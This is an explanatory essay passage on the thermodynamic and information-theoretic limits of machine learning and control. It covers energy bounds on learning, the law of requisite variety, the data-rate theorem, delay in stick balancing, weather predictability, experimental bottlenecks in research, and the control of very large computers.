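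A machine that keeps a memory can therefore reach the lowest possible energy loss only if what it remembers is useful for prediction. The best predictor isn't necessarily the most efficient one, however. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) finds that a system that responds slowly to a regularly rising and falling signal can predict it better than one that tracks it exactly, although the slower system dissipates energy. The exact tracker registers the current value, but the signal passes through that value once on the way up and once on the way down. The slower system's lag helps distinguish the two cases. For some intervals, the slower system holds more information about the future than about the present.

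*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) derives a related minimum energy loss for machines that generate a pattern from a finite memory. These machines lose energy when they discard information about the pattern's past that had no effect on its future.

Still and colleagues assume that the system does not influence the signal, so their result covers a thermometer but not a robot that changes what it sees by moving. The energy is also extremely small. If a computer stored all of Pythia's training data and every bit turned out to be useless, the energy lost to nostalgia would be about 14 billionths of a joule.

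### Entropy and the learning neuron

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, applied similar physics to a model of a single neuron. Each of the neuron's inputs has an adjustable weight, and the neuron has to learn whether to fire in response to each pattern in a fixed list. Thermal noise randomly shifts the weights, while a learning rule pushes them towards values that give the right answers. Goldt and Seifert proved that the total information the neuron acquires about the right answers is at most the total entropy that its weights produce. The entropy each weight produces is the change in its own entropy plus the heat it gives off divided by temperature.

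Learning, like erasure, gives off more heat when it happens faster. In the simplest case, with one weight and one pattern, a sudden push of strength ν releases heat of ν²/2, in units of kT. If the push builds up over ten times the weight's natural settling time, the heat falls to 0.09ν², less than a fifth as much. But a large network that uses Hebbian learning falls short of the limit even when it learns infinitely slowly.

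The right answers in that study were random, so the neuron could only memorise them. In a second paper, *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks*, Goldt and Seifert (2017) gave the neuron examples that followed a rule and tested it on new inputs. They showed that the information its answer to a new input carries about the right answer is at most the entropy that each weight has produced. The result holds for neurons with one weight and for neurons with very many.

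A neuron that is right 90% of the time on a rule with two equally common answers provides 0.53 bits of information about each answer. By this bound, each of its weights must have produced at least 0.53 bits of entropy. For a neuron with a billion weights at room temperature, the minimum energy is about 1.5 × 10^-12 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the version of Pythia with a billion weights took about 7 × 10^9 joules. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but the gap is more than 21 orders of magnitude, so something other than this bound almost certainly determines the energy used in training. The bound is also only a minimum, since a machine can produce any amount of entropy without learning anything.

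### Watts per unit of intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to connect energy to intelligence as a whole. He scores a machine by its weighted performance on a list of tasks, and then makes a key assumption: the score I is at most α times the number of irreversible operations, which are the ones that erase information. Here α stands for the most intelligence an irreversible operation can yield. If the machine takes a time τ and uses F times the Landauer minimum for each of these operations, its power P must satisfy

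P/I ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ).

A machine therefore needs less power per unit of intelligence if it has better hardware (lower F), has a better algorithm (higher α), or takes longer.

The formula follows from the assumption, which is doubtful. Perrier argues that a planner has to merge imagined futures and overwrite its memory, both of which are irreversible. But Bennett's method of running a computation backwards would let a machine keep the decision and reversibly clear the rest of the plan from its memory. The number of irreversible operations then depends mainly on how much the machine keeps and later discards, not on how much thinking it does. Perrier himself says it is unclear how far the link between intelligence and irreversibility extends. Nobody has measured α, so the formula does not yet give a number for any real machine.

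### Learning and control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi, whose paper appeared in February 2026, avoid a single score and propose two measures:

- Learning per joule is the new information that a machine's internal state contains about its environment after a period of learning, divided by the energy used. They call this information epiplexity.
- Control per joule measures how reliably the machine's actions determine what it later observes, again divided by the energy used. They call this kind of control empowerment.

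Suppose a robot is in one of 2^20 equally likely mazes. If it uses 40 joules to learn the exact layout, it gains 20 bits and scores 0.5 bits per joule for learning. If it can then use six joules to reach whichever of eight rooms it chooses, that is 3 bits of control, and it again scores 0.5 bits per joule.

The benchmark for learning is the reciprocal of the Landauer limit, at most one bit learned per kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. By Goldt and Seifert's inequality, a learner cannot gain more information from its data than the entropy it produces. It knows the environment only through the data, so it cannot know more about the environment than it has gained from them. If the machine works in cycles and its memory returns to the same entropy each time, all the entropy it produces leaves as heat, which gives the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest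 the same scale as a plausible yardstick for control but don't prove it.

They also prove that the benchmark fails if the accounting leaves out part of the system. If a memory of n bits is supplied already set to zero, reversible gates can make a perfect copy of n unknown bits in the environment by flipping each memory bit whose matching environment bit is 1. No step erases anything, so a machine that works slowly enough can produce arbitrarily little heat, and the information per joule has no upper limit.

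The missing energy is the energy needed to blank the memory. Clearing n used bits takes at least n kT ln 2, and the Landauer limit holds again once this is counted. Any claim that a machine learns more efficiently than the limit allows should therefore state who supplied its blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend reporting bits per second, because the nearly heatless version takes almost forever.

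Measuring real systems is harder, because nobody can list the possible states of the world that a language model learns about. Takahashi and Hayashi instead measure how many fewer bits a better model needs to encode a text. They compare two Pythia models, with 410 million and a billion weights. By their figures, the smaller one needs 3.44 bits per token and the larger 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits, and training it took about 4.4 × 10^9 joules more. That is about 0.1 bits saved per extra joule of training.

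The number of bits per joule is useful for comparing systems on the same test, but it does not measure their distance from the physical limit, so it does not show that Pythia is 3.5 × 10^21 times worse than physics allows. The billion tokens are an arbitrary choice, and a test text a thousand times longer would have given 100 bits per joule for the same two models. Saved bits also accumulate every time someone uses the model, whereas the limit concerns information that the model acquires once. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number depends on such conventions.

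### What changes in response to error

On today's chips, machines usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The program measures the error on a small batch of examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a model predicts y as θx, where the weight θ is 1, and is given an example in which x = 2 and y = 6. It predicts 2, which is 4 too low. If the program minimizes half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 to θ, making it 1.8. The prediction for the same example rises to 3.6.

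In *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics*, Kobayashi and Dechant (2026) derive a limit on how quickly a model's weights can take in information about the source of the data. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely someone could work out a property of the source from the weights alone. In a test with one weight and batches of 100 examples, the gain per update peaked at 400 units. By the standard formula, each example contained an average of four units, so the best update captured all the information in the batch. A faster chip would have made each update sooner but could not have extracted more information from the same examples. They checked the limit only on simple regression problems, and the results may be less clear-cut for large neural networks.

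Each of the other proposals needs an equivalent of this update. Error correction doesn't count, because it only restores a memory's earlier state, and learning has to change that state for the better.

| Proposal | What changes its internal state in response to error? |
|---|---|
| Silicon chips | Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples |
| Planet-sized computers and Dyson spheres | Not specified, though they could run gradient descent as a program |
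| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | Not specified, and nobody knows how to program it |
| Trainable quantum circuits | An ordinary computer, which adjusts the gate angles after many measurements |
| Black holes | Nothing inside the hole, so a user could only change what goes into the next one |
| Dvali's networks | Nothing, because the connections are fixed; he mentions Hebbian learning but does not work it out |
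| Time dilation | Whatever program the computer runs; the user's journey adds nothing |

Gradient descent would be slow but possible on the largest machines. In a Dyson sphere with a radius of one astronomical unit, combining results from all parts of the sphere and sending back the new weights would take about 1,000 seconds. Training a single model across the sphere for 100,000 updates would therefore take a little over three years. Each update could use an enormous batch, but a larger batch helps only if the extra examples add new information.

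## What a machine needs in order to control its surroundings

A machine that has learned how its surroundings behave may still be unable to change them. Controlling a system means steering it towards chosen states, which usually requires sensing the system's state, deciding what to do, and acting. A faster computer speeds up only the second step. A thermostat performs all three steps, using temperature measurements to choose when to heat. Engineers call this closed-loop control, or feedback. Open-loop control skips the sensing, as when a timer switches off an oven after an hour.

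### Having enough responses

In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described the law of requisite variety, which compares the number of disturbances a controller faces with the number of responses it has. Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at the right temperature. A table can show the result of each of the gardener's responses in each kind of weather.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
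|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | cold | freezing |
| Mild | warm | right | cold |
| Hot | scorching | warm | right |

With all three responses, the gardener can get the right temperature every day. Without a cooler, the greenhouse is warm at best on hot days, so the gardener gets at least two different outcomes. A gardener whose only response is to heat gets three.

Suppose there are D disturbances and R responses, and no two disturbances lead to the same outcome under the same response. The controller must then use some response for at least D/R of the disturbances, and each of those gives a different outcome, so it can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. Thick insulation would relax the assumption that the outcomes differ, because the greenhouse would end up at much the same temperature in different weather.

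The law concerns the number of different actions a machine can take, however much it can compute. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, with its 10^31 bits of memory, would have only two responses if it controlled nothing but an on-off switch. Takahashi and Hayashi's proposed measure, control per joule, follows the same principle.

The gardener also has to know what the weather is. In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a proof that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system, as the gardener does by heating whenever it is cold. People often quote the theorem as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which is broader than what they proved. A regulator can respond consistently to each state without simulating anything.

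### The value of one bit

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd calculated how much sensing can contribute. (This is the same Seth Lloyd.) They proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could manage blindly:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that the controller removes using its sensor, ΔH_open is the most it could remove without one, and I is the number of bits the sensor provides about the system's state.

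Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only flip it or leave it alone. A controller that cannot read the bit removes no entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that reads the bit first can flip a 1 and leave a 0 alone, so the bit always ends as 0 and its entropy falls by one bit. A sensor that is wrong 11% of the time provides only half a bit of information, so the controller can remove only half a bit of entropy.

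The proof has three steps:

1. The sensor's reading narrows down the system's state. If the entropy was H, the average uncertainty that remains is H − I.
2. The controller now acts like a blind controller that starts from this narrower range of states, so it can remove at most ΔH_open.
3. Someone who hasn't seen the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as the controller is. The system's final entropy is therefore at least H − I − ΔH_open.

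In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd add that ΔH_open must be the largest entropy reduction possible across all starting distributions, because an action may remove more entropy from the narrower range than from the original one.

Some actions work well without a sensor. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and the reset that Landauer analysed sets a bit to 0 whatever its value. Such actions release heat. Sensing doesn't avoid this in the long run, because the controller has to erase its old readings, which also releases heat.

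Low entropy is necessary for control, but it isn't enough. A controller that reliably set every bit to the wrong value would remove as much entropy as one that set them all correctly.

### How many bits an unstable system needs

An unstable system keeps producing new uncertainty, so its controller needs a steady supply of information. If small deviations grow as e^(λt), the controller needs more than λ/ln 2 bits per second, a result known as the data-rate theorem. It needs this much because the uncertainty doubles every (ln 2)/λ seconds and each bit can halve it. If the system is unstable in several independent ways, the required rates add up.

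A simple example is a pendulum balanced upside down, with a weight on top of a light one-metre rod:

1. When the rod leans by a small angle θ, gravity accelerates it away from the vertical at a rate of (g/l)θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and l is the length.
2. The lean therefore grows as e^(λt), with λ = √(g/l) = 3.13 per second.
3. At this rate it doubles every 0.22 seconds.
4. The controller needs more than 3.13/0.693, or about 4.5 bits per second.

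That is very little. A standard digital telephone channel carries 64,000 bits per second, enough in principle for about 14,000 such pendulums.

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on an 18-centimetre plywood pendulum steered by two small propellers. A pendulum this short falls faster, and its minimum is 10.56 bits per second. They kept it upright with messages carrying only 8.66 bits per second, as long as no message took more than 6 milliseconds to arrive. The sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far from the truth, so a message's arrival time also carried information, which the theorem counts too. Longer delays make the timing less informative, and when messages could take up to 15 milliseconds, each one had to contain seven bits instead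 of one.

The theorem gives the minimum information needed to keep deviations from growing without limit. Keeping them small takes more, and *Rate-cost Trade-offs in H-infinity Control with Initial State Uncertainty* (2026) studies how much more. The simple formula applies only to linear systems, in which doubling a deviation doubles its effect. For nonlinear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) distinguishes three different problems: holding the system near one point, keeping it within a region, and bringing it back from anywhere.

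### Why delay matters more

Anyone can feel the effect of delay by balancing a stick on one hand. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses this example to explain a limit that no controller can avoid. If uncorrected deviations grow exponentially at rate λ, and the total delay between measuring and acting is τ, the controller amplifies some errors in its measurements by a factor of at least e^(λτ).

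People take about 0.3 seconds to see that a stick they are balancing has moved and respond. In that time, a small error grows by a factor of 2.6 for a one-metre inverted pendulum and about 20 for a ten-centimetre one, which is why short sticks are harder to balance. If the delay rose to one second, the error for the one-metre pendulum would grow by a factor of 23.

The sensor's position also matters. Someone who can see only the middle of the one-metre pendulum, not its tip, amplifies errors by at least another factor of 5.8, and a faster brain wouldn't remove that factor.

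Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, give a formula that separates the effect of delay from the effect of coarse commands. At each step, a deviation grows by a factor a, a new disturbance of size at most 1 arrives, and the controller sends a command of R bits that takes effect T steps late. With the best possible controller, the largest deviation is

(1 + a + a² + ... + a^(T−1)) + a^T/(2^R − a).

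The terms in the first bracket come from delay alone. The results below assume that deviations double at each step, which takes 0.22 seconds for the pendulum.

| Delay in steps | Largest deviation with 2 bits per step | With 10 bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.002 |
| 5 | 47 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,535 | 1,024 |

With a delay of five steps, using five times as many bits reduces the largest deviation by only a third. Removing the delay reduces it almost a hundredfold, even with the coarser commands.

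In this formula, T is the delay minus any advance warning. A controller that sees each disturbance coming five steps ahead can therefore handle a five-step delay as well as a controller with no delay and no warning. A more intelligent controller has an advantage here because it may be able to predict disturbances that a less intelligent one can only react to. The advantage depends on how predictable the disturbances are.

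### How far ahead a machine can predict

For a chaotic system such as the weather, a short formula gives the length of a useful forecast. If errors double in a time t_d, a forecast that starts with an error e and can tolerate an error E is useful for

t_d × log₂(E/e).

Each extra bit of precision in the starting measurements halves the initial error, which extends the forecast by the time errors take to double. If errors double every two days, ten more bits, which make the measurements about a thousand times more precise, add 20 days to the forecast. Adding another 20 days would require instruments about a million times more precise than the original ones.

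The atmosphere may be harder to predict than this. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales, from gusts to clouds to whole storm systems. Each further refinement of the measurements then extends the forecast by less. Suppose that resolving features of 500 kilometres instead of 1,000 adds two days. In a standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's lifetime falls by 37% each time its size halves, so the next halving adds 1.3 days and the one after it 0.8. Ten halvings, down to about one kilometre, add 5.35 days in total, and infinitely many would add 5.40. The theory fits measured winds best at scales below a few hundred kilometres, so the argument is less certain for the largest weather systems.

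The estimated limit for forecasting day-to-day weather is about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues reached that figure in 2019 using detailed simulations. They found that reducing starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics by up to five days.

Work with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted, but hasn't settled it. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to get the best possible forecasts for 2020. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But they found the adjustments by using the weather that followed, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions improved forecasts from another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most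 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

Such models may also be unable to reveal the limit. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors that appears in physics-based simulations. A model without that growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

Steering a chaotic system can take far less information than forecasting it, because the controller keeps taking new measurements. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into rx(1 − x) at each step. With r at 3.7825, the sequence is chaotic, but it has a balance point near 0.7355, which the map leaves unchanged. Errors near that point grow by a factor of 1.78 per step, so holding the system there takes at least 0.83 bits of information per step. In Touchette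 and Lloyd's simulation, small adjustments to r held the sequence close to the balance point for 100 steps, and the chaos returned as soon as the adjustments stopped.

The atmosphere is much harder to control. It is unstable in an enormous number of ways at once, each of which needs its own measurements, and nobody can adjust it through a parameter like r.

### Waiting for experiments

A machine often has to wait for the world to respond. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however quickly anyone can analyse the results. In a column carried by News India Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that intelligence alone can't speed up a cure for cancer, because finding one requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

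Construction causes similar delays. Mukunda cites a historian's calculation that the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. No improvement in the design would have made those plants unnecessary, although a budget doesn't show which part of a project took longest.

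If researchers spend nine years of a ten-year programme waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would shorten the programme to nine years.

The usual reply is that a better thinker would need fewer experiments and could run more of them at once. If 1,000 candidate drugs each needed a two-year trial, testing them one after another would take 2,000 years, while testing them all together would take two years but require 1,000 groups of patients. A model that could reliably rule out 99% of the candidates would leave ten trials, which could realistically run in parallel.

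The reply is right about the number of trials, and Mukunda accepts that intelligence might improve the success rate. His account of the Wright brothers also supports the reply. They tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was much quicker than building and flying 200 gliders. A better understanding of cancer might likewise let researchers replace a five-year survival trial with a blood test after three months, though they would first have to run long trials to confirm that the test predicts survival.

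Running trials in parallel doesn't save time when each experiment's design depends on the previous result. Five rounds of two-year trials take ten years, no matter how many trials each round contains. Mukunda is sceptical of a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. If the important trials take two years each, there is time for two to five rounds. Nobody knows how many rounds the work would need, so neither the prediction nor the scepticism has firm support.

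### Keeping its own parts under control

A very large machine also has to control itself. In a shell of computers with the radius of the Earth's orbit, a signal reporting a problem would take 500 seconds to reach a controller at the centre, and the controller's command would take another 500 to get back. By Leong and Doyle's formula, this delay amplifies measurement errors by less than 1% for a disturbance that doubles once a day, but by a factor of about 1,000 for one that doubles every 100 seconds.

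The practical solution is to put fast local parts under slower, higher levels, as Sandberg suggested for large minds. Matni and colleagues describe how engineers divide the work of flying an aircraft this way. A slow layer plans the route, while a fast one makes constant small corrections to keep the aircraft stable. The layers exchange only a little information, with the slow one sending down the planned path and the fast one sending back the deviation from it.

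Matni and colleagues find the same arrangement in people riding mountain bikes. Riders use vision, which is slow but accurate, to see turns in the trail in advance, and reflexes, which are crude but quick, to deal with bumps. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, which together carry a lot of detail slowly, while the nerve from the balance organs has about 20,000 fibres that are more than four times as thick and carry signals faster. In their model, the largest errors of the two systems add up, so each system can work without waiting for the other.

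In a planet-sized machine, the arrangement would work only if sudden problems were local and widespread ones gave some warning. A hidden fault in software that every part runs would be both sudden and widespread. Matni and colleagues also derive the layers without accounting for random disturbances or errors in the controller's model, and they consider finding a general method for designing such systems an unsolved problem.

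Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is small, but it runs too fast for central control, so only neighbouring bits could correct one another's errors in time. The parts that correct errors would be made of the same hot radiation as the rest of the computer and would make errors too. A black hole would be even harder to control, because nobody can sense what is happening inside it before its radiation comes out.

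Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that a machine can remove random errors only by gathering information about them or pushing entropy out. For this reason, Touchette and Lloyd compare control with error correction, which detects a fault and then undoes it.

A machine that leaves decisions to local controllers has to rely on the programs they run. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, such as never producing a particular output. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

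Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program, especially one written with verification in mind. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the core of the seL4 operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumes that the hardware works correctly. For a program that controls something physical, a proof of safety also depends on a model of the surroundings, and only measurements can show whether that model is accurate.
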